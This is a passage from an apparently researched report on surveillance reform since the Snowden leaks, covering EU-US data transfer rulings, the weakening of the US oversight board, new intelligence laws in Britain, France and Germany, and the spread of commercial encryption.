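Congress does not appear to have enacted any limit on government purchases of personal data as of early December. EPIC and others urged it to close the data broker loophole before renewing Section 702, but Section 702 lapsed in June without either reform bill passing. Wyden's bill was still pending in July. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. In November Sherman was asking for a more modest law requiring federal law enforcement to disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data.

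## European courts, data transfers and the US oversight board

Most of the surveillance reforms Congress has considered since 2013 would protect Americans. Foreigners abroad cannot vote in US elections and generally have no Fourth Amendment rights, and the proposed warrant requirement would not cover searches for their messages. They have still gained some protection, mainly because American technology companies want to keep doing business in Europe. EU judges have twice struck down the arrangement that lets those companies bring Europeans' data to the United States, and both times the US government made concessions on surveillance to get a new one.

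### Why a privacy ruling threatens trade

The EU has generally prohibited the export of personal data since 1995, with exceptions, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) by noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The most convenient exception is an adequacy decision, which lets companies send data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains this standard. Without such a decision, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to follow European rules, but these clauses do not bind the NSA.

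Suppose a hotel chain in Lisbon pays an American cloud company to store its guests' messages. Under Section 702, the US government can order the cloud company to hand over a targeted guest's messages. If European judges decide that American law permits too much of this surveillance, the hotel chain may have to move its data, even though neither company has done anything wrong. Both companies then have a reason to lobby Washington.

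The first adequacy decision for the United States, Safe Harbor, dates from 2000. American companies could join by promising to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, could punish those that broke the promise. But national security requirements overrode the principles, and until June 2013 few people outside the intelligence agencies knew how much that exception might cover.

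### Obama's directive and the end of Safe Harbor

Weeks after the PRISM stories, Schrems, still a law student, complained to Ireland's data protection commissioner about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate because the European Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems sued, and an Irish court referred the question to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

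While the case was pending, Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28) on 17 January 2014. It gave intelligence agencies a year to write new procedures. They could use signals intelligence collected in bulk only to counter espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, threats to American or allied forces, and international crime. They could share a foreigner's personal information only if they could have shared similar information about an American. They had to delete a foreigner's information after five years unless they could have kept similar information about an American or the director of national intelligence approved an extension.

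The agencies wrote the procedures, but the directive restricted how they used bulk data and left them free to collect it. The six permitted purposes covered most of what an intelligence agency would want to do with the data. A foreigner who suspected a breach could not sue, because the directive created no enforceable rights.

In *Schrems I*, decided on 6 October 2015, the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor. It held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that people must be able to go to court about their data. The Commission had never properly established that American law met these standards. The court had no power over the NSA, so the ruling itself did not change the agency's surveillance.

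The Commission and the US government replaced Safe Harbor with Privacy Shield in July 2016. American officials described PPD-28's limits on surveillance in letters to the Commission, and the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to take Europeans' complaints. The agencies had to answer the ombudsperson's questions, but their collection rules had essentially not changed since 2014. The Trump administration then left the ombudsperson post to acting officials until 2019.

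Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act, which became law in February 2016 and lets citizens of approved countries sue over some records shared for criminal investigations. The act did not amend Section 702.

Schrems won again on 16 July 2020, when the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in *Schrems II*. The court found that neither Section 702 nor Executive Order 12333, even with PPD-28, limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary. It also found that the ombudsperson was not a court and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. From that day, more than 5,000 companies could no longer rely on Privacy Shield to transfer data.

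Most data kept moving because the court still allowed standard contractual clauses, provided that exporters checked whether the destination country's law undermined them, and many companies switched to them. Irish regulators did not penalize Facebook's parent company, Meta, until May 2023, when they fined it €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend its transfers. The European Commission adopted a new adequacy decision seven weeks later, so Meta never had to suspend them.

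### A review court inside the Justice Department

The new decision depended on Executive Order 14086, which Joe Biden signed on 7 October 2022. The order replaced most of PPD-28 and borrowed the language of European law. Agencies could collect signals intelligence only for one of twelve listed objectives, and collection had to be necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it. They had to prefer targeted collection, and bulk collection required a finding that targeting could not reasonably obtain the information. The six permitted purposes for using bulk data were almost the same as Obama's. Each agency had a year to rewrite its procedures.

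The order also created a way to complain. If a woman in Lyon suspects that the NSA has read her email, she can go to the French data protection authority, which passes her complaint to Washington through a European office. She does not have to show that anyone spied on her, which would normally be impossible. A civil liberties officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates, and can order the agency to delete data or take other corrective steps. If she is dissatisfied, three members of a new Data Protection Review Court review the case. A lawyer with a security clearance argues for her interests but cannot tell her what is in the file. She then receives a standard reply that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy, but is not told which.

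The Commission adopted the third adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. noyb calls it largely a copy of the two arrangements that the Court of Justice had annulled. That description fits the commercial rules and the list of permitted purposes for bulk surveillance, but it fits the new review court less well, because the review court's decisions bind the intelligence agencies and the earlier ombudsperson's did not.

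The effect on collection is much harder to find. Section 702 had 246,073 targets in 2022, the year Biden signed the order, and 42 percent more in 2025. The increase does not prove that any of the targeting was disproportionate, but the necessity test has evidently not led the agencies to shrink the program. Critics have long suspected that the US government adopted the word "proportionate" without the meaning it has in European law.

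### The Latombe case

The next challenger was Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority. He sued in a personal capacity, according to *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025). The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It was the first time a US data transfer arrangement had survived a challenge in an EU court.

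The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) summarizes the appeal that Latombe filed on 31 October. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent, and that a court created by the executive is not a tribunal "established by law". The General Court had instead considered whether the text establishing the review court provided enough safeguards, regardless of the type of text. These include a rule that the attorney general can remove a judge only for cause.

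Latombe also objects that no independent body has to approve bulk collection in advance. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, required independent approval from the outset when it ruled on British bulk interception in 2021. The General Court read *Schrems II* as requiring only judicial review afterward. Latombe's last objection is to a clause in Biden's order that lets the president secretly add purposes for bulk collection. This looks like one of his stronger points, because Europeans cannot judge whether the list of purposes is narrow enough if they may not have seen all of it.

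The General Court assessed the adequacy of American protection as it stood when the Commission adopted the framework in July 2023, and left it to the Commission to react to later changes. The Court of Justice, which hears only points of law on appeal, will probably do the same. Most of what has happened to American oversight since January 2025 may therefore count for little in Latombe's appeal. The appeal was still undecided on 19 November 2026, according to Duball (2026), *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

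### The oversight board loses its members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose reports did much to discredit the phone-records program, also has a role in the European framework. Congress created it in 2004 on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation and made it an independent agency in 2007. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. They can read classified files and question officials about counterterrorism programs, but they cannot order an agency to do anything.

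The board also needs three members for a quorum and has often had fewer. In late 2011 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board". The Senate confirmed the first full-time chairman in May 2013, a few weeks before the Verizon story, so the board happened to be working when Snowden's leaks began. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that it was down to one part-time member by March 2017. It did not regain a quorum until October 2018.

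Biden's order requires the attorney general to consult the board when appointing judges to the review court. It also invites the board to check the agencies' new procedures and to examine the complaints system every year, and agencies must address its recommendations. Since complainants learn almost nothing, the board is one of the few bodies that could tell Europeans whether the system works.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the board's three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. None resigned, and Trump removed all three. Franklin's and Felten's terms were due to expire the following week, according to Defense One (2025), but LeBlanc's ran until 2028. The fifth seat was already vacant, so Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only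 remaining member. The Record quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that the board "allows American companies to move data effectively around the world".

Felten and LeBlanc sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that Congress had meant the board to be independent and that the president could therefore dismiss members only for cause. The government appealed, and on 1 July an appeals court suspended his ruling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the judges thought the government would probably win because the statute does not clearly limit the president's power to remove members. In September, Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on Obama's 2013 review group, filed a brief supporting the removed members.

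The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of an FTC member. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarizes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The FTC's statute expressly protected its members, and the oversight board's does not, so Felten and LeBlanc now have a weak case. They can still argue that a board which only investigates and advises is different from an agency that enforces the law. On 13 November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with them.

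A court victory might not help the board much. Walton's order allowed Felten to stay on after his term only until 29 January 2026, so a win now would return only LeBlanc. He and Williams would leave the board one member short of a quorum.

In late November 2026 Beth Williams was the only member named in the news releases on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. A policy that the full board adopted in October 2024 lets the staff publish reports without a quorum. In September 2023 the board's Democratic majority had recommended, over Williams's dissent, requiring a judge's approval for searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. In April 2026 the staff warned instead that the fall in FBI searches might cause the bureau to miss threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque, a privacy advocate,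 calling the staff report "a BethCLOB report". But the staff have also criticized the FBI, finding in another report that its process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and had little influence on where it put its resources.

### How long an executive order can hold

*Slaughter* also gave Schrems the basis for a new case. EU law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reported that Schrems had announced a suit in July, but he had not filed it by 19 November. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework.

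Officials on both sides told Duball's audience of privacy professionals that they saw no threat. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said that *Slaughter* mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. She is right about the FTC, which polices companies. But the review court was already vulnerable to the president because, as noyb points out, it is an executive body whose independence rests on an order that Trump can change at any moment. *Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to fix this with an independent body inside the executive branch, though Congress could still give the work to ordinary federal judges.

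Even so, the order has held up better than one would expect from its legal form. Trump kept PPD-28 throughout his first term and had left Biden's order in place as of November 2026, although he has revoked many of Biden's other orders. In July, Williams met the responsible EU commissioner to discuss the board's continuing role under the order. The order has most likely survived because more than 3,700 companies and other organizations take part in the framework. Openly revoking it would give Schrems an easy win and damage American businesses.

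That incentive does little to prevent less visible changes. The president can leave the board empty, add a secret purpose for bulk collection or have his attorney general appoint compliant judges, all without changing the framework's published text. A European court may take years to respond, as *Schrems II* came four years after Privacy Shield began. A ruling against the framework would also penalize the companies without stopping NSA collection. The Commission could act sooner, but it has its own reasons to keep trade moving.

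Under the three tests for a lasting constraint, Executive Order 14086 passes on adoption and has survived so far, but its effect on what the agencies collect is unknown. The board does worse. Its statute is still in force, but it has lacked the members to act as a board since January 2025, so it is hard to count as a constraint at all.

### Whether the leaks rescued the GDPR

Snowden's disclosures may also have shaped European law. The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organizations handle personal data, in January 2012. Companies and the US government lobbied hard against it, and members of the European Parliament had proposed nearly 4,000 amendments by the time the leaks began. The political scientist Agustín Rossi argued in a 2018 article that the disclosures saved the regulation because they made the public care about privacy and weakened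 the business lobby. IAPP also credits the leaks with influencing the regulation but does not test the claim.

The history of one clause supports Rossi. A draft that leaked in late 2011 would have stopped companies from giving Europeans' data to foreign courts or agencies without a regulator's permission. After American lobbying, the Commission dropped the clause before publishing its proposal. In October 2013, four months after the PRISM stories, a parliamentary committee put it back. The final regulation of 2016 contains a weaker version. The maximum fine also rose, from 2 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the Commission's proposal to 4 percent in the final text.

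Research cited in *A Text Mining Analysis of Data Protection Politics* (Ruohonen, 2023) found that amendments from green, left-wing and social democratic members strengthened the data protection bill, while those from liberal, center-right and eurosceptic members mostly weakened it. Yet in March 2014 the Parliament approved the committee's strong text by 621 votes to 10. Some members who had tried to weaken the bill must have changed their minds, or at least decided that voting against privacy had become unwise.

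Ruohonen's own results are less favorable to Rossi. He collected 1,230 questions about data protection that members of the Parliament put to the Commission between 1995 and early 2023, and found no noticeable trend. If the leaks had permanently raised politicians' interest in privacy, the number should have grown. But a short burst of attention in 2013 and 2014 could have decided the bill's fate without leaving a long-term trend. Asking a question also takes far less commitment than voting against an industry.

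European privacy law was also getting stricter for other reasons. In April 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies store everyone's metadata, in a case that Irish campaigners had started in 2006. The GDPR would probably have passed without Snowden, but with lower fines and more exceptions. The leaks seem to have improved the bill when lobbyists were most likely to weaken it.

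The GDPR does not apply to the intelligence agencies whose activities helped it pass. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the regulation limits how Facebook can use a European's messages but not how a European government's intelligence agencies can use them.

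## New surveillance laws in Britain, France and Germany

While the EU was negotiating the GDPR, national parliaments were deciding what their own intelligence agencies could do. Britain, France and Germany had all been tapping international cables under vague statutes and secret rules, or in Germany's case partly without any statute. Each parliament passed a law that authorized the practice and added safeguards, and courts later required more safeguards.

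### Britain publishes some secret rules

In 2013 several campaign groups, including Privacy International, Liberty and Amnesty International, took GCHQ to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the British intelligence agencies. They objected that no public rules governed when GCHQ could receive messages the NSA had collected through PRISM and upstream. The case relied almost entirely on Snowden's documents, according to Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal*.

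During the case the government made some of its secret rules public. The tribunal held in December 2014 that the sharing was lawful from then on, because people could now know roughly how it worked. On 6 February 2015 it ruled that the earlier sharing had broken the European Convention on Human Rights but that the arrangement "now complies", so GCHQ did not have to stop receiving the data. Bernal points out in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others* that this was the first complaint the tribunal had upheld against the agencies in fifteen years.

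Two later cases went slightly further. The agencies conceded that their rules for handling confidential messages between lawyers and clients had been unlawful since January 2010, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2015). In June 2015 the tribunal found that GCHQ had kept Amnesty's emails for too long and had broken its own procedure when it selected emails of South Africa's Legal Resources Centre for examination. The tribunal considered the interception of both groups' emails lawful and proportionate. It would not say whether GCHQ had intercepted anything from the other eight human rights groups in the case.

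### The Investigatory Powers Act

The British government would have needed a new law even without the Snowden leaks. After the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rules on storing metadata in April 2014, Parliament rushed through a replacement that was due to expire at the end of 2016. Ministers had also wanted wider powers before the leaks, but in spring 2013 the Liberal Democrats, then in coalition with the Conservatives, blocked a bill to make companies keep records of their customers' internet use.

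The Investigatory Powers Act became law in November 2016. It allows the intelligence agencies to intercept communications, hack devices and obtain metadata in bulk, and to hold large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. A bulk interception warrant lasts six months and lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the material. A minister signs it, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. An analyst who wants to read the messages of somebody known to be in Britain needs a second warrant for that person, again from a minister and a judge. This is a looser version of the warrant requirement that Congress has refused to add to Section 702. The British rule covers content but not metadata, and the judge reviews the minister's reasons instead of looking for probable cause.

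Before the act, a minister could approve bulk interception alone. Ministers could also use a short clause in a 1984 telecommunications law to order phone companies, secretly and with no time limit, to hand over their customers' call records. GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service, had been collecting records in bulk this way for at least ten years when the government admitted it in November 2015. The NSA's bulk collection of American phone records ended that month. Britain repealed the 1984 clause but let the agencies keep collecting the records under warrants approved by a judge.

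The act also gave ministers the power, which they had failed to get in 2013, to order internet companies to keep a record for up to a year of the online services each customer connects to. Critics called the law a "snooper's charter", and this power did go beyond anything Snowden had exposed.

### Strasbourg's judgment and the 2024 amendments

The campaigners also went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, filing the first complaint in September 2013. The court's Grand Chamber gave its final judgment in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* on 25 May 2021. All seventeen judges agreed that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy. But the court held that bulk interception was acceptable in principle if it had safeguards from start to finish.

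The European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021) lists three defects in Britain's interception regime. A minister had authorized the interception without independent approval. The warrant applications had not described the categories of search terms. Analysts could also use a search term tied to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior approval, even from within the agency. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. By 12 votes to 5, it accepted the rules for receiving intelligence from foreign agencies.

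Big Brother Watch's *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe's highest human rights court* (2021) stressed that agencies across Europe would now need independent approval in advance. The judgment had less practical effect in Britain because it covered only the law of 2000, which the 2016 act had already replaced. Judicial commissioners had fixed the first and most serious defect before the court identified it. The government responded to the judgment by tightening the rules on journalists' material.

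A challenge under EU law had a more direct effect on the new act. The government conceded that the act's rules on access to stored metadata were incompatible with EU law because they allowed access without independent approval and for purposes other than fighting serious crime. In 2018 the High Court ordered the government to amend the rules. As a result, an independent office now decides most police requests for metadata.

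In April 2024, five days after Biden signed the renewal of Section 702, Britain amended its Investigatory Powers Act again, mostly in the agencies' favor. The agencies can now hold datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy under lighter rules, and can search internet connection records more freely for suspects they have not yet identified. The government can also require some companies to warn it before they change their products in ways that would reduce its access to data. It already had the power to demand technical help, which it later used against Apple. The act's first major revision kept the requirement that judges approve bulk interception.

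### France and the "Snowden paradox"

France had been trying to legalize its surveillance for years before Snowden. In January 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy approved a plan for the DGSE, the foreign intelligence agency, to tap the submarine cables that land in France. The plan received €700 million and more than 600 new staff. Tréguer (2017), in *Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox*, traces its apparent legal basis to a clause in a 1991 wiretapping law that left radio transmissions almost unregulated. In a July 2008 white paper, the government admitted that intelligence work lacked "a clear and sufficient legal framework" and promised legislation. It dropped the legislation after a scandal over a police database made the subject too awkward.

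In mid-May 2013, a few weeks before the Verizon story, a parliamentary report led by the Socialist Jean-Jacques Urvoas warned that the French intelligence services were working outside the law and that the European Court of Human Rights might rule against France. After the leaks, Urvoas played down the resemblance between the NSA and the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence agency, writing that the Americans fished with trawls and the DGSE with a harpoon.

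Hardly anyone in France challenged this at first. That autumn Parliament used a military planning bill to widen the agencies' access to metadata, which a 2006 law had allowed only for fighting terrorism. Human rights groups noticed the clause only after an association of internet companies objected to it, too late to have it removed. The groups formed a coalition in January 2014. The government then seems to have slowed its plans for a larger intelligence law, which had become riskier.

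In January 2015 gunmen killed 17 people in and around Paris, including staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and shoppers at a kosher supermarket. Prime Minister Manuel Valls made the intelligence bill part of his response that month, and the government used a fast-track procedure to limit debate. The National Assembly approved the bill by 438 votes to 86 and the Senate by 252 to 67. In the last week of the debate, leaked documents showed that the NSA had spied on three French presidents. The government summoned the US ambassador to protest while parliament was still considering France's own surveillance law (The Intercept, 2015).

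The law allows surveillance for seven groups of purposes, including preventing terrorism and protecting France's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests", according to the translation in La Quadrature du Net's *French Intelligence Laws*. It authorized the cable tapping that the DGSE had been doing since 2008. It also let the agencies place "black boxes" on telecommunications networks to run algorithms over traffic data and look for signs of terrorism.

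Inside France, the agencies now need the prime minister's authorization for each listed technique, after an opinion from an oversight commission of judges, members of parliament and technical experts. But the prime minister could overrule the commission, and people who suspected that the DGSE had intercepted their messages abroad could not go directly to a court. The law also kept the old clause on radio transmissions, which Verfassungsblog (2016) describes as having served for 25 years as a "convenient legal shield" for illegal surveillance. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck the clause down in October 2016 in a case brought by campaigners. Under a 2021 law, if the prime minister overrules the commission, the country's highest administrative court must decide before the surveillance begins, except in urgent cases. The same law made the black boxes permanent, which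 Parliament had originally authorized only as an experiment.

Tréguer's "Snowden paradox" is that disclosures that seemed likely to roll back mass surveillance ended up helping governments legalize it. He argues that the leaks documented the gap between the law and what agencies were doing, which exposed governments to lawsuits and gave them a reason to legislate. The leaks also made legislation politically risky, so France waited until the threat of terrorism had reduced that risk.

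The evidence that the leaks hastened the French law is weak, even on Tréguer's account. Officials had wanted it since 2008, and the controversy of late 2013 seems to have delayed them. The attacks explain the timing much better, and they also explain the fast-track procedure. Terrorism also drove the next expansion. After a truck driver killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, Parliament extended real-time metadata collection, previously limited to people identified as threats, to cover people in their "entourage".

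The leaks had a clearer effect on the opposition. The coalition that formed after them lost the vote in 2015, but it helped block amendments that would have given the agencies even more freedom, and it helped add safeguards to the government's text. Without Snowden, France would probably still have passed an intelligence law after the attacks, but that law would probably have been worse for privacy.

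### Germany's foreign intelligence law

The leaks had more influence in Germany. In October 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, and Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, opened an inquiry in March 2014. Experts, including two former judges of the Federal Constitutional Court, told the inquiry that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had no proper legal basis for intercepting foreigners' communications abroad. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had searched its data with terms supplied by the NSA, some aimed at European governments and companies, and had also spied on friendly governments for its own purposes.

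The governing parties passed a law in October 2016, eight months before the inquiry published its final report. It was the first law to authorize the BND's surveillance of communications between foreigners abroad. The BND could collect traffic from networks and search it without suspecting anybody in particular, and could keep all the traffic data for six months. The law banned economic espionage, restricted spying on EU institutions and citizens, and required the BND to filter out and delete the communications of Germans and people in Germany. A new panel of two judges and a federal prosecutor reviewed some of the surveillance.

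Journalists, mostly foreigners who report on human rights abuses, challenged the law with support from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favor. According to its press release, *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct surveillance* (2020), the court held for the first time that the German state must respect fundamental rights wherever it acts. A foreign journalist in Skopje can therefore claim a protection against German surveillance that American courts would not give her against the NSA.

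The court told legislators to limit the volume of data and the area covered, define the purposes, protect journalists and lawyers, restrict sharing with foreign agencies, and create continuous independent oversight with full access. It also accepted that surveillance without suspicion could be constitutional, and left the old law in force until the end of 2021. On the day of the ruling, erdgeist (2020) acknowledged that mass surveillance could continue, in *German Federal Constitutional Court demands more oversight on BND spying*, a post on the website of the hacker association Chaos Computer Club.

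The replacement law took effect in January 2022. It created an Independent Control Council, whose court-like body of six members must approve the BND's main surveillance measures in advance, except in emergencies. The law limits collection to 30 percent of the transmission capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, which the BND seems very unlikely ever to reach. It also explicitly allows the BND to hack foreign computer systems.

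On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed another reform, by 308 votes to 190 with 71 abstentions, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). One reason for the timing was that the Constitutional Court had given legislators until the end of the year to fix the rules on the BND's surveillance of communications between Germany and other countries. But the government's main argument was Russian sabotage, and it used the bill to do much more than fix those rules. The BND would be able to shut down the servers of foreign state hackers. The domestic intelligence service would be able to enter homes secretly in some circumstances, analyze data with AI, and match faces against images on the internet, as beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports. Oversight of the services would move to the Independent Control Council.

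The Greens mostly abstained. Their spokesman, Konstantin von Notz, supported the BND's new rules and the council's role, but rejected the domestic powers and predicted serious trouble in the Constitutional Court.

### Whether legalization was a defeat

Reformers can make a strong case that they lost. None of these laws ended the cable tapping, and each gave the agencies powers that they had not clearly had before. Legal deadlines helped governments because they could add new powers to bills that parliament had to pass, as Britain did in 2016 and Germany in 2026. Tréguer calls the result "rule by law", in which governments use statutes to protect what they want to do. openDemocracy's *The paradox at the heart of the Snowden revelations* warned that without proper oversight the leaks would only have made surveillance more intrusive.

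But public laws also gave opponents something to challenge. The German complaint targeted the 2016 law, and the court could test each provision, which would have been much harder with a secret practice. The British act also helped to expose a breach. MI5 had kept intercepted data longer than the rules allowed, and a 2019 inspection by the new commissioner's office confirmed how serious the problem was. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had been breaking the law for years.

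The laws also differ in how much control they took from the executive. Britain and Germany gave judges or a court-like body a veto over bulk interception before it starts. France left the decision with the prime minister, and its stronger 2021 rule covers domestic surveillance but not the DGSE's interception abroad. A government that wants to legalize a practice may therefore give up much or little control over it, and the number of new laws does not show which.

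The British and German vetoes pass the first of the three tests for a lasting constraint, and they have survived so far. They also changed practice in the limited sense that agencies must now persuade someone outside the government. It is unknown whether the agencies collect less, because none of the three countries has published figures that allow a comparison with the years before 2013.

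## Encryption by technology companies

Britain, France and Germany all kept tapping cables after 2013, but much of the traffic became unreadable because technology companies encrypted it, though no law required them to. The encryption covered foreigners as well as Americans, and it came faster than most of the legislation.

### Why the companies acted

On 30 October 2013, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were tapping the private fiber links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centers outside the United States. Google encrypted a Gmail message on its way from the user's browser to the company's servers, then decrypted it and sent unencrypted copies to other data centers as backups. A hand-drawn NSA sketch had a smiley face and the words "SSL added and removed here!" at the point where the encryption stopped. SSL is the older name for the technology that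 encrypts web connections. In one 30-day period, the NSA's collectors sent more than 181 million records back to the agency.

PRISM rested on legal orders to the companies, but the tapping took place abroad under Executive Order 12333, so the agencies needed neither an order to Google nor a judge's approval. Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?* quotes Ben Wizner, Snowden's lawyer, as saying the government was "breaking in the backdoor". Google engineers cursed the NSA in public posts under their own names. Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, likened government snooping to an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for state-backed hackers.

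Companies also had a financial motive for adopting encryption. In August 2013 a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion in foreign business over three years. Germany's government announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with Verizon. The larger losses never occurred, and American companies now dominate the European cloud market, but executives could not have known that in 2013. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, was probably right that the companies "scrambled to regain trust" (Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*).

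### What each kind of encryption blocks

Google approved a plan in 2012 to encrypt the links between its data centers and sped it up in June 2013. Yahoo announced its own plan in November 2013 and finished by the end of March 2014. An agency that taps those links now gets encrypted data. It can still obtain a foreign target's messages by sending the company a Section 702 directive, because the company holds the keys. This kind of encryption therefore pushes collection toward a route with named targets and some court supervision, whereas the usual worry about substitution is that closing one route pushes collection toward a less supervised one.

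HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. If a man reads about depression on a large medical site, somebody tapping the cable can usually still see which site he visited and how much data he received, but not which page he read.

Phone encryption protects data stored on the device, so it did not affect the NSA's cable tapping. From iOS 8, released in September 2014, Apple tied the keys for most of an iPhone's data to the owner's passcode, so the company could no longer unlock a seized phone for the police. Google promised default encryption for new Android phones that autumn, then let slower models ship without it for another year.

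End-to-end encryption gives the strongest protection because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. WhatsApp finished introducing it for more than a billion users in April 2016, using a protocol developed for Signal. The government can still order WhatsApp to reveal who messaged whom and when, but the company has no readable messages to hand over. A cloud backup can undo this protection. Apple had encrypted iMessage end to end since 2011, but it held the keys to most users' iCloud backups and did not offer to give them up until it introduced Advanced Data Protection in December 2022.

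Whittaker's main criticism is that companies still decide who gets this protection. She cites Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska woman who went to prison after helping her daughter get an abortion. Prosecutors relied on Facebook messages that Meta, the site's owner, had stored in readable form and handed over. Meta did not make end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger until December 2023, more than ten years after the leaks.

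### How far the leaks caused it

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, publishes the best long-running data on web encryption, which come from the Firefox browser. A website needs a certificate to offer HTTPS. Certificates used to cost money and take effort to get, which discouraged many owners of small sites.

| Date | Pages loaded over HTTPS | Other causes at the time |
|---|---|---|
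| Early 2014 | roughly 30% | |
| End of 2015 | 39% | Let's Encrypt opens to everyone in December |
| End of 2016 | 49% | |
| End of 2017 | 67% | Chrome starts to label some unencrypted pages "Not secure" |
| End of 2018 | 77% | Chrome labels all of them |
| February 2020 | 81% | |

The share of the web using HTTPS rose by about five percentage points a year in the two years after the leaks and by 18 points in 2017, which suggests that free certificates and browser warnings did more to spread encryption than the scandal did. The founders of Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, began work in 2012 and incorporated their nonprofit in May 2013, weeks before the Verizon story, so Snowden did not inspire it. Gmail began using HTTPS by default in 2010, after hackers in China broke into Google.

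But the causes are hard to separate, because the leaks also influenced the people who applied the pressure. When Chrome's security team proposed the warnings in December 2014, it cited the internet engineers' declaration against mass surveillance. Treating browser pressure as a separate cause would therefore understate Snowden's influence. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that the leaks had sped up the adoption of commercial encryption by seven years. He attributed the figure to the NSA, which published no method, and both he and the agency had reason to blame Snowden. For the web as a whole, an acceleration of a few years seems plausible.

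The effect on email was probably larger, since a few big providers could encrypt most of the traffic. In June 2014 Google reported that 40 to 50 percent of the email between Gmail and other providers traveled unencrypted, and published figures showing which providers were responsible. Farrell, Badii and colleagues report in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* that more than 90 percent of email between servers was encrypted by 2023.

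### The engineers' declaration and their ten-year review

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers on the internet communicate. Its participants are mostly engineers from companies and universities. In May 2014, after a discussion of more than 1,000 emails, the IETF adopted a short statement, RFC 7258.

*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines an attack as behavior that subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement. Motive is irrelevant because an intelligence agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same techniques, and a protocol cannot distinguish between them. The IETF's engineers promised to "mitigate" such monitoring, meaning to make it more expensive or easier to detect, not to prevent it. Anyone designing a protocol must be able to explain,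 if asked, whether pervasive monitoring is relevant and what they did about it. The IETF cannot make companies use its standards, so by itself RFC 7258 constrained only the people who write those standards.

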